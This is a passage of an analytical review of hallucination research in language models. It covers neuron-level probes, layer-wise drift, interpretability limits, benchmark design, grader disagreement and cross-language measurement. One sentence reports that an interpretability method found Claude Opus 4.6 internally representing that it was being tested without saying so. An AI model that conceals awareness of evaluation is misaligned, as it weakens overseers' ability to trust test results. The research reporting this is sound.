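The searches on different datasets also found few neurons in common. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Yet the NQ-Open classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ questions, so different sets of neurons can evidently carry much the same information.

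The selections were far from random, though, since two random sets that small would almost never share four neurons out of 348,160. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 appeared in the sets for Gemma on TriviaQA, Gemma on BioASQ and MedGemma on BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues propose it as a target for further tests and do not claim that it encodes hallucination. Its reappearance in MedGemma is less surprising than it would be in an unrelated model, because Gemma and MedGemma share an origin.

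### Why sparse selection can be arbitrary

For example, suppose that neurons A and B always make the same contribution, x, and that the classifier predicts best when its total is 2x. It can give A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 0, do the reverse, or give each a weight of 1. All three choices give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty, because the weights add up to 2 in each case.

Now suppose B's contribution is 1% larger than A's in the questions the researchers happened to use. The classifier needs a weight of only 1.98 on B to reach the same total. Using B alone therefore requires the least weight, so B becomes an H-Neuron and A does not. In another sample, A's contribution might be slightly larger, and A would be the H-Neuron instead. Cavus and colleagues attribute this observation to the statisticians Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie, who described it in 2005.

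An L2 penalty instead leads the classifier to spread weight across similar neurons. A weight of 2 on one neuron gives a penalty of 2², or 4, while a weight of 1 on each of two neurons gives 1² + 1², or 2. If the same total weight were spread across twenty similar neurons, each would get 0.1. All twenty could then rank below an unrelated neuron with a weight of 0.5, even though their combined weight is four times as large. Low agreement between the two methods is therefore expected when there are groups of similar neurons, and it doesn't mean that the H-Neurons are uninformative.

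The classifier also cannot show which neuron the model uses. If later layers respond only to A, switching off B would change nothing, even though B predicts errors just as well. If they respond to both, switching off B would remove only part of the combined effect.

### What switching the neurons off did to accuracy

Cavus and colleagues also scaled the chosen neurons and measured accuracy on 500 questions, repeating each condition with five random seeds. As a control, they intervened on the same number of random neurons from the same layers.

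| Model and questions | Unchanged | Switched off | Doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Switching off the neurons chosen in Gemma lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. The grader counted refusals as wrong, so the drop could come from more false answers or from more refusals. Lower accuracy therefore doesn't rule out that these neurons cause hallucination.

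Suppose that the unchanged model gives 248 right answers, 222 wrong ones and 30 refusals to the 500 questions. After suppression, it gives 236 right answers, 12 fewer than before, so its accuracy is 47.2% however many of the other questions it refuses. If it still refuses 30 times, its wrong answers have risen to 234, and suppression has made hallucination worse. If it now refuses 80 times, its wrong answers have fallen to 184, as the over-compliance account predicts.

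Cavus and colleagues interpret the drop as confirming that the chosen neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones. The figures support this only weakly. Random neurons account for 1.4 points of Gemma's 2.4-point drop, and the significance test compares the suppressed model with the unchanged one, not with the control. In MedGemma, the random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as the chosen ones. Doubling the neurons also lowered accuracy in both models, which looks more like a general disruption than a specific effect on hallucination.

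Cavus and colleagues chose neurons with either positive or negative weights, so some of those they switched off may have been more active in correct answers. They did not repeat the compliance tests, so the evidence for a link to over-compliance still comes from the original experiments. They also acknowledge that they did not check whether the interventions harmed the models' general abilities.

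A more informative experiment would report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. It would also switch off neurons that correlate closely with the chosen ones, a control that Cavus and colleagues suggest but have not run. If those neurons had the same effect, the chosen ones would be interchangeable with others in a group.

### The standard of evidence for a root cause

If a classifier can detect errors on new questions, the activity it uses contains some information about errors. That information might come from whatever produces the error, from the obscurity of the question, or from the wording of the answer, as seems partly true of Obeso and colleagues' probes.

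Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that common methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for chance. Gao and colleagues avoided that error by testing their classifiers on new questions. They could also have fed the same questions and answers to a model with random weights. If its neurons predicted the original model's errors equally well, the signal could not depend on what the original model had learned.

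Researchers can show that a set of neurons influences a model's behaviour by intervening on them, at least at the strength used. To show that the neurons influence hallucination in particular, the intervention must change the number of false answers more than the same intervention on comparable neurons, without making the model worse at everything. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because other neurons may take over when researchers switch off the chosen ones.

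Unique localisation is the stronger claim that the behaviour depends on these neurons and not on others like them. To support it, different samples and methods must identify roughly the same neurons, and similar neurons used in their place must have less effect. The H-Neurons do not meet this standard. Cavus and colleagues suggest that the H-Neurons are a small sample from a larger group of correlated neurons that carries information about hallucination.

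A developer who only wants to detect likely errors can use any neurons that predict them reliably, but someone who wants to remove the cause by editing a few neurons needs to know whether other neurons would perform the same function.

Even if hallucination could be traced to one set of neurons and no others, those neurons would not necessarily be the root cause. If right-or-wrong rewards taught a model to guess, that tendency must be stored somewhere in its weights, and certain neurons might produce it. The reward and the neurons would then belong to the same explanation, with the reward as the earlier cause. A researcher could test for this link by training copies of the same base model with and without credit for abstaining, then comparing what the neurons do in each.

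### Drift from one layer to the next

In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) look for the layer where an answer goes wrong rather than for the neurons responsible. In one example, the word "river" in the prompt makes clear that "bank" means a riverbank, but a small model answers as if it meant a financial institution.

The method takes the model's internal state at the position where the answer will begin. At each layer, it compares this state with the list of numbers that the model uses to produce each word, and keeps the closest words. It then replaces the part of the prompt that most supports one of these words and measures how far the probability of another of these words falls. For each layer, this maps which ideas are active and which parts of the prompt support them.

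A contextual alignment score summarises each map:

score = A / (A + B)

A is the state's total similarity to the words that fit the context, and B is its total similarity to the words that fit the competing meaning. If A is 3 and B is 1, the score is 0.75. Bhatia and colleagues say the competing meaning has begun to take over when the score falls below 0.8. In the bank example, words about rivers still dominated at layer 15, but by layers 23 and 27 words about money had largely replaced them.

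They attribute such errors to associations from the training text that overwhelm the prompt. When a prompt described Elon Ganor, a little-known technology entrepreneur, a model gave Elon Musk a much higher probability than Ganor. The error about Obama's birthplace is similar, so their explanation could cover some mistakes that a signal for unfamiliar names would miss.

Across the test questions, lower scores in the final layer went with more errors (correlation −0.863). Bhatia and colleagues count every wrong answer on these questions as a hallucination. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the final layer's state directly determines the next word. A state that is closest to "money" will usually produce an answer about money. Calculating the score also requires knowing the right answer beforehand, so it could not be used to detect hallucinations in ordinary use. Reporting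 how well the score in early or middle layers predicts errors would be more informative.

Bhatia and colleagues also had a judge model rate how faithfully different methods explained the errors. Their own method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.59 for the next best. But the judge saw only the prompt, the answers and a short written explanation, so it could not check the explanation against the model's internal activity. Bhatia and colleagues warn that their maps may create an illusion of understanding.

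The causal evidence is also weaker than for the H-Neurons in one respect, because Bhatia and colleagues changed words in the prompt but not the drifting state itself. A researcher could test the drift's effect by copying the state from a run in which the model understood "bank" correctly into the run that failed, one layer at a time, and seeing where the answer changes. The account may not carry over to long conversations with large assistants, since the four models have between 135 million and 1 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and the main tests use short, deliberately ambiguous prompts.

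The two approaches could be compatible. A group of neurons might push the state towards a common association at certain layers, and the maps would show this drift. Nobody seems to have checked whether H-Neurons contribute to it.

### How far full explanation has got

A complete account of how a model works would settle these questions, but researchers are far from having one. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes attempts at the Alignment Research Center to understand very small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network that the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed. Gemma 3 4B has about nine million times as many parameters as that second network.

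Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that by December 2025 Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable parts, but this proved difficult, and it now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still aims to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, so it has moved away from complete explanations more than from partial ones.

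One alternative is to translate internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. A more accurate reconstruction indicates that the description preserved more of the state. When applied to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so. Describing the internal state behind a wrong answer might similarly reveal doubt that the reply left out. However, the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description may read well and still be wrong, and researchers have to confirm it by other means.

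Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the view that individual neurons are too tangled to study. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron "poles" (apparently a neuron's positive and negative sides) in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on what counts as one job.

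If the estimate is right, neurons are sensible units to examine, but a behaviour such as hallucination could still depend on hundreds of them. The contribution ratio's failure to distinguish positive from negative activations would also matter, since the two might have different effects. Gao and colleagues do not report which texts activate the neurons they study most strongly. Looking at those texts for neuron 4146 in layer 16 of Gemma would be an easy way to see whether it responds to pressure from a user, to obscure names or to something else.

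## Whether benchmarks can tell one cause from another

A benchmark score reveals a cause only if the test varies that cause and keeps everything else the same. The search for H-Neurons did not meet this condition, because the right and wrong answers came from different questions. Most hallucination benchmarks have the same weakness to a greater degree, because they differ in who asked the questions, how the false answers arose, who graded them and which answers count toward the hallucination rate. Any of these differences can change a score even if the models behave the same.

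### Where the false replies come from

Detection benchmarks need replies that contain hallucinations. Researchers can get these by instructing a model to write something false, looking for errors in models' answers to prepared questions, or collecting errors from people's real conversations with chatbots.

HaluEval, from 2023, gets its hallucinations mainly by instructing ChatGPT to write answers that sound plausible but are wrong. In each of three tasks, including dialogue, it pairs 10,000 hallucinated examples with 10,000 correct ones.

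*HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) includes both induced and natural errors, so the two can be compared. It is built from 4,094 FaithDial conversations, in which each reply should be based on a passage. For each of 18,357 turns, GPT-4 wrote one reply that contradicts the passage and another that adds something the passage cannot support. Five other models answered the same turns normally. GPT-4 labelled 21,706 of their 91,785 replies (23.6%) as hallucinated, and Luo and colleagues call these errors spontaneous.

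Induced errors can be blatant. In one example, the Chicago area has more than four million employees according to the passage. When the user asks how large the city is, GPT-4's false reply describes it as "quite small", with around a million employees. A model trying to follow the passage would seldom contradict it so plainly.

Simulated conversations such as those in DiaHalu are made without instructing a model to write falsehoods, but the researchers still choose the topics. Ren and colleagues argue that prepared questions are simpler and more alike than real users' questions, so their benchmark, AuthenHallu, uses only real conversations.

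### What real conversations show

AuthenHallu's 400 conversations come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chats from April to August 2023. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations with exactly two questions and two replies, and removed any that were unsafe or contained redacted names. They also dropped groups of conversations that mostly asked for stories or code, because errors in these are hard to judge objectively. They grouped the remaining 25,600 or so by topic and chose the conversations nearest the centre of each group. The sample should represent typical short questions well, but not unusual ones or programming.

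The hallucination rate was 31.4% across the 25 models that wrote the replies, but it reached 60% on mathematics and on dates and calendars. Of the 251 errors, 157 conflicted with facts, 85 with the user's input and only 9 with the earlier conversation. The last figure is unsurprising because the second reply had only one earlier reply to contradict.

Ren and colleagues then asked six open models to find the errors, giving them no web search or worked examples. For comparison, the table also includes a detector that flags every reply.

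| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 63.3% | 64.5% | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.9% | 72.1% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.9% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4% | 49.0% | 51.6% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 45.8% | 50.8% | 48.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.0% | 27.9% | 38.5% | 36.7% |
| Flags every reply | 31.4% | 100% | 47.8% | 47.8% |

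The best detector's F1 on single exchanges was 63.91%, about ten points below the 73.8% that pairs of annotators scored against each other. Four of the six detectors scored within four points of a baseline that flags everything, or below that baseline. None of the six was a leading commercial model, so the best current systems may do considerably better.

Only Qwen 3 improved when the detectors were shown the first exchange while judging the second reply, and it improved very little. This was a weak test of context, because half of the judgements were of first replies and stayed the same. Majority votes among several models didn't beat Qwen 3, which suggests that the models tend to miss the same errors.

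The detectors were also poor at identifying the type of an error. Gemma did best, with a weighted average F1 of 69.9%, but it identified none of the nine conflicts with the earlier conversation. Labeling every error a conflict with facts would have scored about 48%, higher than two of the six models. A developer therefore could not have relied on these models to sort errors by type as a first step toward inferring their causes.

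### Giveaways in induced errors

Luo and colleagues trained their own detector, HalluJudge, on 60% of their data and compared it with GPT models. Two-thirds of the replies in the induced set are hallucinated, compared with less than a quarter in the spontaneous set, so F1 and plain accuracy are hard to compare across the two sets. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because guessing scores 50% on both.

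| Detector | Induced errors | Spontaneous errors |
|---|---|---|
| HalluJudge | 98.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 81.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.9% | 54.8% |

*Balanced accuracy.*

All five did better on induced errors. HalluJudge was nearly perfect on them but not much better than guessing on spontaneous ones, even though it had trained on about 55,000 spontaneous replies.

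In the induced set, the false replies may differ from the sound ones in ways unrelated to whether they are true. GPT-4 wrote all the false replies, while people wrote the sound ones, which came from FaithDial. A detector could therefore do very well by recognising GPT-4's style. Length is another possible clue. Luo and colleagues told GPT-4 to match the sound reply's tone and exceed its length by no more than six words, but the false replies could still be a few words longer on average.

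Researchers could check whether the detector relies on stylistic cues by training it on the replies alone, without the passage or conversation. It would still recognise some false replies from general knowledge. But if its accuracy stayed near 98%, most of its success would have to come from style, because it could no longer compare a reply with its source.

The gap may also come from the labels. When GPT-4 labelled the spontaneous replies, it had worked examples and a correct reply to each message. When tested without them, the same version of GPT-4 reproduced those labels with a balanced accuracy of only 66.5%. Some of the spontaneous "errors" may therefore be doubtful cases rather than subtle hallucinations.

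Whichever explanation matters more, a detector's high score on induced errors is a poor predictor of how well it will work on a chatbot's ordinary mistakes.

### When graders disagree

The choice of grader can change a hallucination rate severalfold. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 23.6% of replies from the five models. When Luo and colleagues later had HalluJudge grade new replies from the same models to the same conversations, the rates averaged only 6.0%. HalluJudge's accuracy figures imply that it finds about 18% of the spontaneous hallucinations that GPT-4 finds, which would account for the difference. If GPT-4's labels are roughly right, the rates of 2.8% to 13.4% that Luo and colleagues report for 21 models are much too low.

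This matters because HalluJudge was used in an experiment that does vary a possible cause. Each model replied once with a history of correct reference replies and once with a history of its own replies. Most models hallucinated slightly less with their own history, although one would expect them to hallucinate more if errors build up over a conversation. One version of GPT-4, for instance, went from 8.9% with the reference history to 6.7% with its own.

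That is weak evidence against errors building up. Most of the models' own replies probably contained no error, so few errors could have carried forward. The user's messages also came from the original conversations and may not have fitted what the model had said. A grader that misses four hallucinations in five could easily miss a real difference, particularly if the two histories led to replies in different styles.

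Checks against human judgement can miss such problems. Annotators approved 93.7% of HalluJudge's explanations of what was wrong with a reply. But they saw only replies that the detector had flagged, so the check could not reveal hallucinations that the detector had missed. One of the three annotators was GPT-4o rather than a person.

Automatic measures of explanation quality do not always match annotators' judgments. GPT-4's explanations scored 40.0 on BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference, while HalluJudge's scored 32.1. But annotators approved 93.7% of HalluJudge's explanations and 89.4% of GPT-4's.

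Some models do not seem to judge the content at all. Luo and colleagues also showed models a sound reply and a false one and asked which was false. A 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek was right 99.8% of the time when the false reply came second and 0.3% of the time when it came first, because it almost always picked the second reply. If the researchers had tested only one order, they could have mistaken this for near-perfect detection or near-total failure.

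### How the denominator changes a ranking

Even when graders agree on every answer, the rate depends on what the wrong answers are divided by. AA-Omniscience, a generation benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is a good example. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision, defines two of its main measures as follows:

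hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

net score = % right − % wrong

The first formula excludes questions the model answered correctly. The rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. If A is the percentage right and S is the net score, the percentage wrong is A − S, and the rate is (A − S) / (100 − A).

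Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads the benchmark. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it answers about 12% incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%. The table compares Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical, more cautious model.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
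| Right | 79% | 30% |
| Wrong | 12% | 14% |
| Partly right or no answer | 9% | 56% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 14% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 13% | 32% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 57% | 20% |

The cautious model has a much lower hallucination rate by the benchmark's definition, yet a user who asked both models the same questions would get more false answers from the cautious one. A model that never answered would score 0%. Something close to this happened on the first version of the benchmark, where Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which apparently has only a billion parameters.

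Models with the same net score can also have very different rates. On that version, Claude Fable 5 had a net score of 43 and got 65% right, so its rate was about 63%. A model with the same net score that got 55% right would have a rate of 27%.

Different models have led on different measures since the benchmark appeared. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Grok 4 had the highest accuracy and Claude models the lowest hallucination rates. The best models then had net scores only slightly above zero, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

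Since then, short factual questions have become much easier for the leading models. Artificial Analysis removed questions that no longer separated the models, which lowered most models' net scores. Fable 5.2's score of 67 therefore comes from a harder set of questions than the near-zero scores of November 2025 did.

Removing easy questions can lower a model's net score without changing its hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and leaves 20 unanswered. Its net score is 40 (60 right minus 20 wrong), and its hallucination rate is 50% (20 wrong out of the 40 it didn't get right). If the testers drop 40 questions that it got right, its net score falls to zero, but its hallucination rate stays at 50%.

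Models do not seem to have scored higher on the test by memorising the questions that Artificial Analysis has published. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated and differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

The hallucination rate comes closer than most scores to measuring one cause, the tendency to guess, because it ignores the questions a model gets right. But each model fails on a different set of questions. A model that knows more fails on fewer questions, and a larger share of these may be cases where it confidently follows a misleading association, like the one between Obama and Chicago. It could then have a higher hallucination rate than a weaker model without being more willing to guess. Comparing two models only on questions that neither answers correctly would reduce this problem.

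### Whether PRISM isolates causes

In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to build a benchmark that shows why models fail. Each of its 9,448 items is meant to test one of four causes.

- **Knowledge error:** the model has stored a false or outdated fact.
- **Knowledge missing:** the model does not have the fact.
- **Reasoning error:** the model has the facts but combines them wrongly.
- **Instruction-following error:** the model knows and reasons correctly but breaks an explicit rule, such as a word limit.

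A language model assigned each item a cause, and another scored how clearly the item tested only one cause. Eighty specialists then reviewed the candidates. About 28% of the initial 33,000 items remained. Wu and colleagues tested 24 models and defined the hallucination rate as 100 minus the score, so every lost point counts as hallucination.

| Model | Knowledge error | Knowledge missing | Reasoning | Instructions | Average |
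|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.8% | 6.4% | 19.7% | 15.8% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.3% | 12.8% | 17.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8% | 5.6% | 24.7% | 15.4% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.8% | 6.2% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5% | 14.0% | 54.5% | 23.4% | 29.4% |

A single score would hide differences between the models' profiles. For example, Gemini 3 Pro did better than Claude Opus 4.5 on reasoning and instructions and worse on knowledge. But these columns identify causes only if each test item isolates one cause, and many items do not.

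The most basic difficulty is that the cause of a failure depends on the model as well as the question. When two models get the same question wrong, one may have learned a false answer while the other never learned any answer. PRISM assigns each question to one category before any model has answered it. For instance, its knowledge-error items include questions from TruthfulQA, which a model could fail as easily from not knowing the answer as from having learned a false one.

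A label can misidentify the cause of an error, as in one of Wu and colleagues' examples. A small Qwen model is given a passage that falsely places Albert Einstein's birth in Paris, and it answers "Paris". Wu and colleagues present this as a case of missing knowledge, but the model's reasoning includes the correct birthplace, Ulm, and it follows the passage because the user supplied it.

Many of the missing-knowledge items are questions about something private, invented or recent, and the expected answer is "no info". These items test whether a model abstains when its instructions give it that option. One is about Netflix's purchase of Warner Bros., so a model with newer training data could answer correctly and still be marked wrong. Most models scored at or near 100% on the invented subjects, so those items do little to distinguish between models.

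Other items in this category come from existing question sets, and missing knowledge doesn't easily explain some of the results. On SciQ, a collection of science exam questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.0% and the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.3%, although Gemini almost certainly has more scientific knowledge. The instructions for this group of tasks require a one-word verdict of true, false or "no info", so the scores may depend more on how a model interprets those options than on its knowledge.

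The categories also mix abilities. The knowledge-error category includes 196 questions on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, although the instructions tell the model not to rely on world knowledge. More than a third of the reasoning items ask a model to summarise, simplify or extract information from a text. Unsupported claims in these replies are faithfulness errors, for which faulty reasoning is only one possible cause. In programming tasks, a quarter of the score is for readability, so correct but untidy code counts as partly hallucinated.

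Some instruction items appear to reward false statements. One requires an explanation, without commas, of why 32 grams of almonds contain 396 calories. That figure is impossible, since 32 grams of pure fat has only about 288 calories, but the scoring rule seems to check only for commas. Another set of instructions includes a worked example in which the product of 8 and 9 must be given without digits or the letter E. The answer provided is "SIXTY-TWO", which follows the rule but is wrong, while the correct answer, seventy-two, contains an E.

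Wu and colleagues also tested which scores change when a model is fine-tuned. They compared a base version of Llama 3.1 8B with one fine-tuned on step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. The failure rate fell from 95.0% to 89.1% for mathematics, but rose from 43.2% to 67.0% for knowledge errors, from 12.0% to 29.6% for missing knowledge and from 35.3% to 61.9% for instructions.

They interpret this as a trade-off, in which improving a model's reasoning weakens its memory and its ability to follow instructions. But many PRISM tasks, including the knowledge ones, require an answer in an exact format. A model trained to write out its reasoning might give an explanation where the task requires one word, and lose the point even if it knew the answer. Rescoring the replies for content alone would show whether the fine-tuned model had lost access to facts.

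A test needs several versions of the same item to isolate a cause. A researcher could ask where Einstein was born and require a one-word answer, then ask again with a passage that states the correct answer, and again without the one-word limit. If the passage fixes the error, the model lacked the fact or could not recall it. If removing the limit fixes it, the format caused the error. Calderon and colleagues used a similar design to separate missing facts from failed recall.

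### Errors that a database can expose

Task-oriented dialogue is a good setting for such tests because developers can check the system's claims against a database and can often examine each stage separately. Pan, Cadamuro and Groh, in *Exploring Hallucinations in Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Narrow Domains*, used an early ChatGPT model for all four stages of a booking assistant and had people check 500 outputs from each.

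| Stage | What it does | Hallucinated outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Domain detector | Decides whether the request is about a taxi, hotel or something else | 6.0% |
| State tracker | Records the details the user has given | 17.0% |
| Dialogue policy | Decides what the assistant should do next | 28.8% |
| Response generator | Writes the reply | 17.6% |

In one case, a user asked for a taxi to a museum and ChatGPT classified the request as one about attractions. In an assistant that passes each stage's output to the next, this error would affect every later stage. Here each stage seems to have received correct input from an existing collection of conversations, so its errors did not come from earlier stages. The figures therefore show where errors arise, which a score for the final reply cannot show. They don't show why the policy stage failed most often. It may have had the hardest task, or the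 people who wrote the original conversations may have made choices that the model could not have predicted.

Pan and colleagues also made false test items without asking a model to invent them. For each conversation, they borrowed a correct output from another conversation, choosing one that was related to the request but unlike the right answer. True and false items therefore come from the same source, so style should be less of a clue to which items are false than in HalluDial. A borrowed output can still stand out if, for example, it mentions an address unrelated to the conversation.

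A more recent approach uses logic to check whether every detail in a conversation fits the database and the other details. *Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction* (2024) set out the idea, and Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini (2026) use it in *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs*.

| Name | Food | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Taberna | Spanish | Cheap |
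| Espana | Spanish | Moderate |
| Beirut | Lebanese | Cheap |

A user asks for Spanish food, and the assistant replies that there are three Spanish restaurants. When the user asks for a cheap one, the assistant suggests a restaurant called Beirut. The number conflicts with the database. The suggestion matches the database but conflicts with the user's request, so a program that checked each statement only against the database would miss this second error.

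To find such errors, Labruna and colleagues first have GPT-4o mark every detail that could vary, such as a type of food, a price or a number of restaurants. They then apply six kinds of rule. One requires each detail to be of the right type, so that "north" cannot be a kind of food. Two cover the conversation: details that refer to the same thing must match, and alternatives in a single list must differ. The other three compare statements that there are no restaurants of some kind, at least one, or exactly n with the database. For the number in the example, the rule is

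x = number of restaurants in the database that serve Spanish food

so x must be 2. A program called a constraint solver works out every combination of details that satisfies all the rules. If the real conversation is not among them, it contains an inconsistency, and the nearest valid combination suggests a correction, such as replacing "three" with "two" and "Beirut" with "Taberna".

The method detected inconsistent conversations with 75.9% accuracy. The solver applies the rules exactly, but its verdict depends on how accurately GPT-4o marks the details. If a user changes from Spanish to Lebanese food halfway through, for example, the system has to recognise a new request rather than a contradiction. The rules cover only details in the database and counts of its entries, so they would miss an invented claim about a restaurant's friendly staff.

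A broken rule shows what the reply conflicts with, but not why the model wrote it. In the example, the assistant may have counted every restaurant in the database instead of only the Spanish ones. A developer could test this by adding an Italian restaurant and asking the same question several times. If the assistant usually reports four Spanish restaurants, it is probably counting the whole list. If it still reports three, the error has another cause.

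## Whether differences between languages are real

A grader's mistakes can distort any hallucination rate, but they are a particular problem when comparing languages, because the same grader may be good at English and poor at Icelandic. English is a high-resource language, meaning that developers have a lot of text to train models on. Icelandic and Odia, a language of eastern India, are low-resource. Several studies report that models hallucinate more in low-resource languages, but the difference could come from the models or from the grader's mistakes.

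Models may score worse in a language such as Icelandic because they really do make more errors in it. They may have learned fewer of the facts its speakers ask about, or they may have learned a fact from English text and be unable to recall or express it in Icelandic. The lower scores may instead come from faulty tests. A translated question may be unclear, an expected answer may have several spellings, or a detector trained on little Icelandic may flag accurate sentences. More Icelandic training text could help to close a real gap, but it would not fix the tests.

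### Translated conversations in Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin

Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, studied dialogue directly. They took two collections of English conversations, BlendedSkillTalk and DailyDialog, had GPT-3.5 translate them into Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin, and checked the translations by hand. They then scored replies from six models. They conclude that the models hallucinated very little in Mandarin and significantly more in Hindi and Farsi, and they attribute this to the amount of training text. (They also call Mandarin a low-resource language, which contradicts that explanation.)

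The study reports three automatic scores instead of a count of hallucinated replies. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reply's wording matches a reference reply, here the translated reply from the original conversation. FactCC is an existing classifier built to check whether a summary agrees with its source. The third score comes from natural language inference (NLI), in which a classifier judges whether one text follows from another. On all three, a higher score is meant to indicate a better match.

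| Model and conversations | Hindi | Farsi | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, BlendedSkillTalk | 97.65 / 42.46 | 99.59 / 17.63 | 99.70 / 80.53 |
| GPT-3.5, DailyDialog | 89.92 / 55.07 | 99.90 / 29.99 | 99.90 / 26.83 |
| GPT-4o, BlendedSkillTalk | 98.06 / 29.20 | 99.39 / 20.02 | 98.27 / 88.54 |
| GPT-4o, DailyDialog | 99.90 / 8.09 | 99.90 / 5.51 | 99.90 / 93.56 |

*FactCC score / NLI score.*

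GPT-4o's Hindi replies on DailyDialog score 99.90 on FactCC and 8.09 on NLI. The two metrics can't both be measuring hallucination accurately, since one rates the replies as almost perfectly consistent and the other as almost entirely inconsistent. GPT-4o's FactCC score is exactly 99.90 in all three languages, which suggests that FactCC passes nearly every reply.

The conclusion about Mandarin therefore depends mainly on the NLI scores, which are highest for Mandarin in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception is GPT-3.5 on DailyDialog, where its Mandarin score is 26.83, the lowest of the three languages. The same model scored 80.53 in Mandarin on BlendedSkillTalk. This difference of 54 points is about as large as the typical gap between Mandarin and Hindi on BlendedSkillTalk, so the choice of conversations can evidently matter as much as the language.

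ROUGE-L is no more helpful. Its scores never exceed 4, apparently out of 100. GPT-4o's score for Mandarin is only 0.02, possibly because Chinese is written without spaces between words. Software that splits text at spaces would treat a whole clause as one word and match it only to an identical clause.

Even a well-built similarity score would be a poor test of hallucination in open chat, where many different replies can be equally good. One message in the study is "What kind of clothing do you like?" GPT-4o's reply, that it is an AI and has no personal preferences, is true but would score badly against a reference in which a person says they like jeans. The reply "I wear jeans every day" would score better, although it is the kind of invented personal detail that FaithDial's editors removed. A similarity score can also miss a serious error, since "The train leaves at nine" and "The train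 leaves at five" differ by only one word.

NLI has a related problem. "They're six and eight" does not follow from "How old are your kids?", because a reply in a conversation is supposed to add information. A low NLI score may therefore result from a hallucination, a change of topic or an ordinary answer.

Some of the replies that Das, Hasan and colleagues quote are clearly poor. When asked in Hindi how old the kids were, GPT-3.5 said it would be happy to help answer. This hints at a real weakness in Hindi, though the reply is more irrelevant than false. To find out how common such replies are, native speakers would have to read a random sample of replies in each language.

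### How detector errors create a gap

Most larger studies use a detector trained to find false or unsupported statements, but such a detector can show a difference between languages where none exists. If a model hallucinates in 20% of its replies in both language A and language B, but the detector works better in A, the measured rates can differ. How well the detector works in each language depends on its sensitivity, also called recall, and its specificity, which is the share of sound replies it doesn't flag.

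| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| Hallucinated replies flagged, per 100 replies | 16 | 12 |
| Sound replies flagged, per 100 replies | 8 | 16 |
| Reported hallucination rate | 24% | 28% |

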